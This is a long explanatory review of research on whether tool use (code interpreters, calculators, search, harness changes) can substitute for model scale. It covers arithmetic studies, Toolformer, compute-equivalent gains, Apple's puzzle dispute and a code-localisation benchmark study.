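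In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write eight-digit products directly, starting from the last digit. The models quickly learned the last two digits and the first, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Training had stalled at a point where no small change to the parameters reduced the error. Fewer than 1% of the answers were right, and a model with 12 layers did no better than one with two.

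Two layers were enough with different training, however. Bai and colleagues trained the same small network on examples with the working written out, then removed the working bit by bit until the network had to do every step internally. It then got 100% of the answers right. Training the network to keep track of the running sum also worked.

Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers struggle to learn connections between distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that multiplication has these connections only when the numbers are written in a line. Wei put the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, it multiplied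 numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits) without error in the tests. A transformer with 6,625 parameters also learned the single step perfectly, but failed on longer numbers when it had to repeat the step.

Wei's grid starts with all the digit products in place, and the training data consisted of correct steps of the method. The experiment therefore shows how small the rule is, but gives little evidence about whether a model could learn it from ordinary text. Both studies suggest that exact multiplication depends much more on suitable training or design than on size. This would be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since every procedure might need its own training or design. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, adds that many known fixes work only if developers build them in before training starts. A code interpreter can run any procedure that someone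 can program, and it works with a model that has already been trained.

### How well models calculate without tools

Models that win medals at mathematics competitions still make mistakes in addition. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Misaligned columns and mishandled carries accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

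Larger models generally did better, but none stayed reliable as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

A larger model does not always do better, even within one model family. *Close enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% of a set of multiplications right, more than Qwen3.5-2B did.

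Ni tested somewhat newer models on 44 combinations of task and number format, including fractions and scientific notation. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on numbers of ordinary length but 40.2% on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning fell from 92.5% to 63.4%. When Gemini 3 used extended reasoning, writing out long working before answering, it scored 85.0% on the longer numbers but used 21 times as many tokens per question. Its score on ordinary numbers dropped to 86.4%, so the extra working also introduced mistakes.

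The effect of writing out intermediate steps is clearest for multiplication. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use tools.

| Model and amount of reasoning | Correct products | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 14.2% | 21 |
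| GPT-5, maximal | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| gpt-oss-120b, maximal | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 42.2% | 11,901 |

Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out hidden tool use, so the commercial models' scores are upper limits on what those models can do without tools. Even so, GPT-5 has evidently learned to multiply, but it needs thousands of tokens to do it.

### What one multiplication costs

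Suppose a model with 70 billion active parameters has to multiply two 20-digit numbers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The token counts below are assumptions.

| Method | Tokens (assumed) | Operations by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | 2,000 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Call to a calculator or interpreter | 50 | about 7 × 10¹² |

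The processor that carries out the call needs very little computation by comparison. It works on 64-bit words, which hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a 20-digit number may need two words. Multiplying each word of one number by each word of the other then takes four multiplications, followed by some additions.

The assumed 2,000 tokens is close to what gpt-oss-120b used for somewhat shorter numbers, and GPT-5 used over four times as many. The tool call therefore takes at most a fortieth of the compute under these assumptions, and is also more accurate. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to read the question and the tool's description.

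Nearly all the remaining computation goes into the model writing the call, so using a smaller model would save far more than improving the calculator. A model with 1 billion parameters could write the same 50 tokens in about 10¹¹ operations, 2,800 times fewer than the large model uses for written working. This is the most favourable case for tools over scale, because copying two numbers into a call takes little skill. If the numbers have to be found in a badly written contract, the small model may well pick the wrong ones.

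Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches". A model that uses a calculator has to recognise each calculation, write it down and wait for the result, and it cannot work with the intermediate numbers internally. They instead turn each number into a single token whose encoding contains the number's binary digits. A model of 117 million parameters learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly this way. This gives a third route to exact arithmetic, besides a bigger model or a tool, but the model must be trained to use the new number format.

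### From calculators to programs

A calculator performs one operation at a time, so the model still has to keep track of the steps. In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had a model write the whole solution to a word problem as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. They called this a program-aided language model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex got 72% right this way. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, got about 57% right when it wrote its reasoning in prose.

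The comparison cannot show how much scale the interpreter replaced, because OpenAI had not published Codex's size and PaLM had no interpreter. In a more informative test with larger numbers, Codex's accuracy fell from about two thirds to less than a quarter when it reasoned in prose, but stayed above 60% when it wrote programs. The method also required a minimum level of coding skill. An older OpenAI model that was poor at writing code did better with prose.

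Larger models and better training have since eliminated the interpreter's advantage on the original problems, where calculations are short, and the leading models now get more than 95% of GSM8K right. The results of Bie and colleagues suggest that the advantage is still large when calculations are long.

### Two theorems about what tools add

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) wanted to prove that tools give a model abilities it would not otherwise have. They began with a limit on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training algorithm makes its successful answers more probable. The algorithm cannot reinforce a solution that the model never produces. Lin and Xu argue that tools remove this limit.

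A solution is reachable if the model produces it with at least some small probability ε. One theorem states that, for some problems and some values of ε, a model with tools can reach every solution it can reach with text alone, plus others. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same m bits whenever that input is repeated.

1. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can still write anything that a text-only model can write.
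2. Now take a problem whose answer includes the oracle's output for a particular input. A model with access to the oracle can ask for the output.
3. A text-only model has to guess m random bits, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
4. Its chance of writing the full solution is therefore 2⁻ᵐ times that of the model with the tool. For large m, some ε lies between the two probabilities, so only the model with the tool can reach the solution.

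With 256 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But the proof depends on the oracle following no learnable rule. Like today's exchange rate, its output is information that a model of any size lacks. Real functions do follow rules. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical counterpart of the oracle, but a text-only model could in principle compute it by writing out every step. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about whether code can replace a skill.

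The first step is also too weak to support the theorem. A model with a tool could still write the same text as before, but the probability might fall below ε because the model tends to write code instead.

Their other theorem is more relevant to the question because it concerns the length of the working. Lin and Xu treat two solutions as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm, and they call a strategy feasible if some version of it fits within a given token budget. A program that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens, whether N is a hundred or ten million. Describing every check in prose takes a number of tokens proportional to N. At 10 tokens per check, ten million checks would take 100 million tokens. So for any budget, some problem is large enough that the program fits and the prose does not.

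Three things limit how far this result reaches:

- **Another method may be short enough.** Adding the numbers from 1 to N one at a time takes N steps, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the same answer in one line. The theorem rules out one strategy for the text-only model, which may still find the answer by another.
- **The program needs its data.** Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single command. If the million coefficients are in a file, the command is enough. If the model has to type them into the program, the tokens run out either way.
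- **The budget is fixed.** A larger budget allows larger problems in prose, although some problems will always be too large.

Parameter count does not appear in either theorem. Each compares a model with a tool to the same model without one, and assumes that the model will write the right call or program. A small model may fail to write the right program even when one fits within its budget.

### Competition mathematics with and without code

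Lin and Xu also tested this in practice, using Qwen3-8B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter, then compared it with the ordinary text-only Qwen3-8B. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The tests included AIME 2025, an American competition, and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

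| Attempts per problem | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with code | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, the model solved more problems in four attempts with code (64.4%) than in 64 attempts without it (62.7%). After 256 attempts, it had solved 15.4% of all problems only with code and 1.8% only without it. That 1.8% is small, but it confirms that having a tool can change what a model does on problems it could already solve.

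Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, since the text-only model in this comparison had none. Extra training is less likely to explain the gap at 256 attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning without tools helps on the first attempt, but that the original model often overtakes the trained one after many attempts. In this comparison, the model trained with code stayed ahead throughout.

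Running code seems to help with more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would go toward solving it. Code helped most on the problems with high ratings, but on those rated 2.5 or lower, which depend mainly on mathematical insight, the model with code still led the model without it by about 9% after 256 attempts.

The model's written solutions suggest how code helps with such problems. In one, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain kind of polygon fits inside a circle. It first turned the geometry into an equation, which took some insight, and then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that worked. In another, it checked a guess numerically on particular cases before looking for a proof. These tests grade only the final answer, so a numerical search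 can succeed without the extra work a full proof would require.

Every result in the experiment comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the interpreter's benefit changes with scale. The interpreter clearly improved that model, but a larger one might have gained less, as the replacement claim predicts, or just as much.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Planning a solution and carrying it out are easier to separate in puzzles than in competition problems. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had no tools and had to list every move.

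The models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty, and they wrote less reasoning as they approached it. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a basic limit in the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied that the test counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, too many for the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so every answer counted as a failure. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they mostly wrote a correct one. Zhao Song and colleagues later gave models a Python interpreter and an external scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models beat ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, whereas in Apple's tests their advantage had vanished on the hardest puzzles.

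The output limit does not explain every failure, because models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight to ten disks, or 255 to 1,023 moves, and a list of that length would have fitted. A more likely cause is that small errors add up, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only about a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 right. Running code avoids this problem. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the program probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The replies show that a model can state a procedure that it cannot carry out by hand, but not that it could devise one for an unfamiliar problem.

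### A puzzle that models cannot have memorised

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a test from random logical rules, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each rule is a list of terms, and each term contains one switch and three of twelve data bits. A term is on when its switch and all three bits equal 1. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are on, and 0 otherwise. A model gets the first g terms and 32 examples with their outputs, and has to name the three data bits in the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

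The solution is tedious but not hard:

1. For each example, count how many of the known terms are on.
2. If the count is odd, flip the example's output. The result is 1 only when the unknown term is on.
3. Collect the examples where the result is 1, and find the data bits that equal 1 in all of them. With enough examples, only the three correct bits remain.

The method is the same for any number of known terms, but more terms require more work. Half of the known terms are switched on in a typical example, so 255 terms require about 4,000 checks. Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with high reasoning effort.

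| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms ended in server errors. Counting them as failures would still leave it at 88%.

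Much smaller models also did well with code. Without it, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters were close to guessing by 31 terms, so a larger model can handle more terms before it fails. With code, the reasoning versions of both remained accurate at 127 terms, where the two leading models without code got 3% right. On this task, running code helped more than any increase in model size tested.

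Which model wrote the code still mattered. At 127 terms, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model often needed to run only one program, whereas the 4-billion-parameter one needed several rounds of running and correcting its program. Versions of the two models without extended reasoning scored higher with code but became less accurate as terms were added. The leading models scored so close to 100% with code that any further benefit of size would not have shown up in the test.

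The small reasoning models did better because they ran their programs, not because writing them made their thinking clearer. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with code, then stopped them from running anything on the next. The models could still see the program that had just worked and had three chances to revise their answers, but they got at most 0.4% right, no better than guessing. Extra tokens don't explain the benefit either. At 31 terms, using code raised the total number of tokens by about 35% at most, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer than they had without it.

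Koplow and colleagues designed the task so that each step has one correct answer that a short program can find. In an article about the study, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026), a co-author cautions that the results do not show how often models fail in the same way on less tidy problems, such as those in ordinary language. Many of these problems have no exact procedure that a program could run.

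### Scientific simulators

Scientists have spent decades writing programs for problems that are hard to reason about in words. In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, Corin Wagen argues that AI systems will keep using such programs however capable they become. Wagen builds simulation tools for chemistry and materials science at the company Rowan, and acknowledges this bias.

Simulating how a drug molecule moves inside a protein takes expertise. Someone has to repair the protein's recorded structure, choose equations for the forces between atoms, and decide how long to run the simulation. Wagen thinks current models can often work all this out, given time and several attempts. But in a project with many such steps, a ready-made tool saves the model from working it out again each time. An interpreter alone would not do this, because the model would still have to write the simulator.

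The other part is about cost, and it applies the multiplication example to science. Chemists identify molecules partly from their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. Wagen reports that Claude can predict features of these spectra about as accurately as some standard chemistry software, but would rather give Claude a specialised prediction program, which is quick to run and easy to update with new data, and use the model itself to work out structures from spectra. Using a leading model for thousands of routine predictions would be too expensive.

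Wagen gives no figures for this, and the saving must vary a good deal. A quick NMR predictor almost certainly takes less computing than generating thousands of tokens with a large model. A long molecular simulation may take more computing than the reasoning it replaces, but people run it because no model could do the same calculation in text.

Simulators' answers are also often approximate, unlike a calculator's. Wagen notes that docking programs, which fit a molecule into a protein, are fairly good at showing whether the molecule is too big for the space but poor at predicting how strongly it will bind. A model that uses these programs has to distinguish the reliable results from the rest.

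## How much extra training is a tool worth?

Running code added 16.6 points to Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition, and search added 16 points to a much smaller model's score on factual questions. These similar gains may represent very different amounts of progress, because points are easier to gain on some tests than on others. The compute-equivalent gain makes them comparable by expressing each as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score as much. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure and estimated it for three tool-using systems and for many other ways of improving a trained model, such as better prompts.

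### Calculating the gain

In principle, the calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p, without the tool.
2. Give a model with the same training compute the tool, and measure its score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the tool.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes that developers split their compute well between parameters and data. If they trained the larger models badly, C′ comes out too high and the tool looks more valuable than it is.

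The third step can take a lot of compute, because it may require training several large models to find where their scores reach p*. Davidson and colleagues searched published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with a tool outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute and still scored lower, the gain must be more than 20. Where a paper gave scores for at least three sizes of model without the tool, they could also fit a curve to the scores and read C′ from it.

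### How Toolformer taught itself to use tools

Toolformer, Meta's 2023 model, shows how the estimates work and where they go wrong. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They wanted the model to learn when a tool would help without having people label thousands of examples, so they had GPT-J label its own training text:

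1. A prompt showed GPT-J a few passages with tool calls written into them and asked it to add calls to a new passage. For most tools, the researchers kept up to five places where the model gave at least a 5% probability to starting a call, and sampled up to five calls at each.
2. A program ran all the calls and collected the results.
3. The researchers checked whether each result made the next few words easier to predict, and threw away the calls that did not help enough.
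4. They put the remaining calls and results into the original text and trained GPT-J on it.

The check in step 3 uses the model's own prediction error on the five tokens after the call:

loss = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + … + w₄ log p₄).

Here p₀ to p₄ are the probabilities that GPT-J gives to the tokens that actually come next. The weights fall from 1/3 to 1/15, so a call counts most when its result helps predict the tokens immediately after it. Schick and colleagues computed this loss with the call and its result in front of the text, with only the call, and with neither. They kept a call only if including the result brought the loss below the lower of the other two by a set margin, usually 1. A margin of 1 means the following tokens became about 2.7 times as probable on average. Testing the call without its result matters because a well-chosen question can itself make the next tokens easier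 to predict.

In one call that passed the filter, GPT-J looked up the length of the Nile just before the text gave it as 6,853 kilometres. Another passage reported that 85 patients, 23% of a larger group, had been admitted to hospital alive, and GPT-J used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the rest of the sentence, so the filter removed the call. Useful calculations were so rare in ordinary web text that more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand calculator calls.

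### What the tools added

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer with its tools switched on and off, and compared it with the original GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3. None of the prompts contained worked examples.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing facts) | 31.9% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
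| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 12.8% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 20 times as many as GPT-J, which took about 1.5 × 10²². Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that tool use improved performance on these tasks as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

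GPT-3 beat Toolformer on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where Schick and colleagues had switched off the question-answering tool and the model mostly relied on the search engine. Toolformer could make only one call per question, so it could not rephrase a failed search. For question answering, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with Meta's OPT-66B instead and estimated a gain of more than 7. The translator brought no significant improvement, which corresponds to a gain of about 1. The estimates for this one model therefore range from about 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

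Their other two tool estimates are for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser, and RETRO's method of adding retrieval to a model that has already been trained.

| System | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT | More than 13 on questions needing long answers | About 0.01% |
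| Retrieval added to a finished model | More than 43 on one set of texts, 8 to 17 on another, almost none on two others | Less than 3.3% |

The extra training took little compute because it was short. WebGPT was trained on about 6,200 human demonstrations, which came to between 10 and 25 million tokens of training, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. These percentages exclude the work of giving the demonstrations. For Toolformer, they also exclude the compute GPT-J used to write and check tool calls, most of which the researchers discarded.

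### Why these numbers do not apply generally

A small model's win over a larger one sets a lower limit on what a tool is worth only if the models differ in nothing except scale and the tool. GPT-J and GPT-3 came from different developers, who used different training text. Such differences can matter a lot. On Dateset, GPT-J scored 3.9% without any tools and GPT-3 scored 0.8%, so the same rule would credit GPT-J with a more than 20-fold gain from a tool it didn't have.

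Extra training also raised Toolformer's arithmetic score without any tool calls. With its tools off, it got 14.8% on ASDiv, slightly more than GPT-3. Schick and colleagues think it improved because its training text included many worked calculations. GPT-3 had no comparable practice or training in following instructions, and may have lost points just by answering in the wrong form. Turning the calculator on raised Toolformer's score from 14.8% to 40.4%, but the comparison with GPT-3 can't show how much compute the calculator is worth.

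A good part of the apparent saving on fact questions comes from using a second, larger model. Toolformer passed 98.1% of these questions to Atlas, a language model with its own text store. The version of Atlas it used in the tests has 11 billion parameters, more than Toolformer itself, but Davidson and colleagues counted only GPT-J's training compute and not that of Atlas. The calculator is better evidence that ordinary software can replace scale.

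WebGPT's figure of 13 measures the value of more training in using a browser, not the value of the browser itself. It comes from comparing models that could all browse. Training them on eight times as many demonstrations improved them more than increasing their size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters did.

Davidson and colleagues also report a gain of more than 220 for WebGPT on TruthfulQA when the system could write several answers and choose the best. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and its makers found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on it. If more training barely raises a score, or lowers it, almost any improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training.

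They saw the same problem when they checked one of their estimates against different models. For chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, they first estimated gains of around 9 on several tests. They based those figures on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. With newer models and mostly less mathematical tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05. They did not repeat this check for the tools.

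The search experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues allows a better comparison, because it used three sizes of model trained in the same way. The smallest scored 24.8% with search, while the largest scored 14.6% without it, on 76 times the compute. The gain on those questions is therefore more than 76. Without search, 76 times the compute added only 5.8 points, so extending that trend to 24.8% as a straight line against the logarithm of compute would give a gain of about 150,000. The comparison with SmolLM3-3B, which had different training, suggests a gain in the thousands. These estimates differ widely, but they all imply that search is worth a lot to a very small model answering factual questions.

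The gain also depends on model size. Schick and colleagues repeated their method, with three of the five tools, on four GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Models below about 775 million parameters scored much the same with tools as without, except that some benefited from the Wikipedia search engine, probably because it is easier to use. As model size increased, scores without tools rose, but the models also got better at using tools, so the gap between scores with and without tools stayed large.

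Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the extra compute needed to match a model with a tool can differ from the compute that the tool lets a developer save. A gain of 20 for GPT-J does not show that a model trained with a twentieth of the compute could match GPT-J if it had the tools. If trained on the same text, that model would have about 335 million parameters, well below the size at which the calculator began to help.

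Even a reliable estimate would apply only to tasks like those in the test. More training tends to improve a model at most things, while a calculator helps only with questions the model can't answer because of the calculation. If a tool supplies something that no training could, such as today's date for the Dateset questions, C′ does not exist. Researchers also tend to choose tests that show their method at its best, which inflates the published gains.

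### One model with and without tools

Comparing the same model with and without tools avoids the problem of mismatched models, and AI developers now often publish both scores. They do so, for example, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, specialists wrote the questions to have clear answers that a quick internet search will not find.

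Both scores are available for three of Anthropic's models from 2026. A web summary, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the scores for Claude Mythos Preview. A reader's list of results from Anthropic's *System Card* gives those for Mythos 5, and the website Tabbit gives those for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
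| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

With 2,500 questions, chance gives each score a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the gains are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain. They are small compared with what search adds on simple factual questions, which is expected because the test's makers designed it to resist searching.

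The scores with tools do not isolate the effect of the tools. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, but its harness also condensed the context every 50,000 tokens and let the model continue for up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9 points may come from this longer working time. To stop the model from finding the answers online, Anthropic blocked known pages that discuss the test, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong.

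From April to September, scores without tools rose by 4.1 points while scores with tools stayed at around 65%. The replacement claim predicts this kind of plateau. But in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% with tools. That is 9.2 points higher than Fable 5.1 with tools, a gain more than twice as large as the one Fable 5.1 got from tools. Since both models had tools, most of the improvement probably came from the new model or from a better harness.

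None of these gains can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because Anthropic does not publish how much compute it used to train each model, and successive versions differ in more than scale. Lin and Xu tested tools on a model of only one size, so their mathematics results cannot be converted either.

Tests of web browsing often have no sensible tool-free score for comparison. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and 93.3% when several copies of the model worked together. Both scores depend on browsing, so the 5.3-point difference comes from organising the work differently.

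### Gains that hide losses or fade with training

The difference between two scores is also only a net figure, since a tool can spoil answers that the model would otherwise have got right. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates these effects for a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. The tool's effect on accuracy has four parts:

- **Call gain:** the model fails without the tool but succeeds after calling it.
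- **Schema gain:** the model fails without the tool but succeeds when the tool is available, even though it does not call it.
- **Call harm:** the model succeeds without the tool but fails after calling it.
- **Schema harm:** the model succeeds without the tool but fails when the tool is available, even though it does not call it.

The net effect is the two gains minus the two harms. Measuring them separately makes it possible to tell whether training has taught a model to get more out of the tool or just to make fewer mistakes with it. Lin and Xu's olympiad results were also net figures. The 13.6 points that code added after 256 attempts were a slightly larger gain minus a small loss.

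A tool's value can also change while the model stays the same size. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained one vision model by reinforcement learning, once with tools for examining images and once without. The version with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak accuracy, 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined, while the version without tools kept improving. The accuracy that the tool-trained model gained from having the tools available peaked at 0.064 after 125 training steps and later fell to 0.036. The researchers suspect that the model was gradually learning to do some of the tools' work itself.

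The model could not learn to do everything the tool did. A vision model usually shrinks a picture before processing it, so some details never reach the network, whereas a zoom tool can go back to the original. The researchers took questions that the tool had helped the model answer and ran the tool again on the shrunken picture. If the evidence was still there, the model could in principle learn to use it without the tool. Otherwise, further training could not replace the tool unless the developers also let the model see more of the picture.

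### A gain from the harness alone

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like tasks in which a model has to work out the rules by trying things. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed only how the harness retained the model's earlier reasoning and managed its context. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens.

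The changes only gave the model better access to its own earlier work, and didn't add a calculator, database or search engine. If a harness discards the reasoning behind a move, the model may have to work out the same rule again on the next move, which wastes tokens and risks a new mistake. OpenAI says that better context management stops agents from repeating work, which is consistent with the drop in tokens.

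Harness changes do not always matter this much. Tabbit reports that Fable 5 scored 21.4% on a scientific computing test in the harness used for the public leaderboard and 24.7% in Anthropic's own setup, a difference Anthropic considers within the noise. Harness changes also do not always reduce the computation a system uses. GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on a coding test when a harness let it explore and test many possible programs. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10 from this harness, which used about 80 times as much computation on each problem.

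The ARC-AGI-3 result also makes it harder to measure how much a tool adds, because a model's score without tools depends on its harness. If OpenAI had introduced a new tool together with the new context handling and published only the scores before and after, the tool would have appeared to add 25 points even if the model never called it.

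## Do small models with tools match large models?

When researchers report that a small model has beaten a large one, the two systems usually differ in more than size. One may have tools that the other lacks, a better harness, or extra training on the kind of question in the test. The result's implications for tools and scale depend on which of these differences are present.

If a small model with tools beats a large model without them, tools lower the scale needed for the tasks in that test. Showing that tools replace scale would require the small model to perform about as well as a large one with the same tools.

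The easiest comparison to misread is between a small model trained for one kind of task and an off-the-shelf, general-purpose large model. Even if both have the tools, the small model may win because of its training, and the large one might have gained just as much from that training. Such a result shows that a small model has enough capacity for the task, but not that tools made up for the missing parameters. Toolformer's better results than GPT-3's had this problem, and the two models also differed in their access to tools.

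### Finding the code behind a bug

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) measures how much search tools help models of different sizes find the code responsible for a bug, which they must do before they can fix it. Bellam set the hypotheses and success criteria in late October 2026, before running any of the test tasks.

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects and the fixes programmers eventually made. A model had up to 30 turns to explore the project and submit a ranked list of functions to edit. It succeeded if its first ten entries included every function that the real fix changed. Bellam chose 500 tasks and ran each five times for every combination of model and tools. The nine models, six from the Qwen3 family and three from Google's Gemma 4, had no training specific to this task.

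Bellam compared four sets of tools. All four let a model read files, list directories and run grep, which finds lines of text that match a pattern. One set had only these basic tools, one added an embedding search, one added a code graph, and one added both. The embedding search takes a description and returns the ten functions whose text is closest to it in meaning. The code graph records which parts of a program contain, import or call which others.

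In a placebo condition, the model had all the tools, but the embedding search and the code graph returned random functions from the same project, in the usual format. A model that improved just because it had more tools to try would improve with the placebo too.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Basic tools | All tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.8 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
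| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0 | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.0 | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 |

Bellam calculated the gains before rounding. The gain for Qwen3-32B narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The Gemma 4 12B result is weak evidence because the model ran out of turns or context in 55% of its attempts and submitted no answer.

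Qwen3-32B led Qwen3-4B by 17.5 points with the basic tools and by 10 points with all the tools, so the extra tools made up for part of the difference in size. With all the tools, Qwen3-14B did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, so parameters beyond 14 billion brought no benefit on this task.

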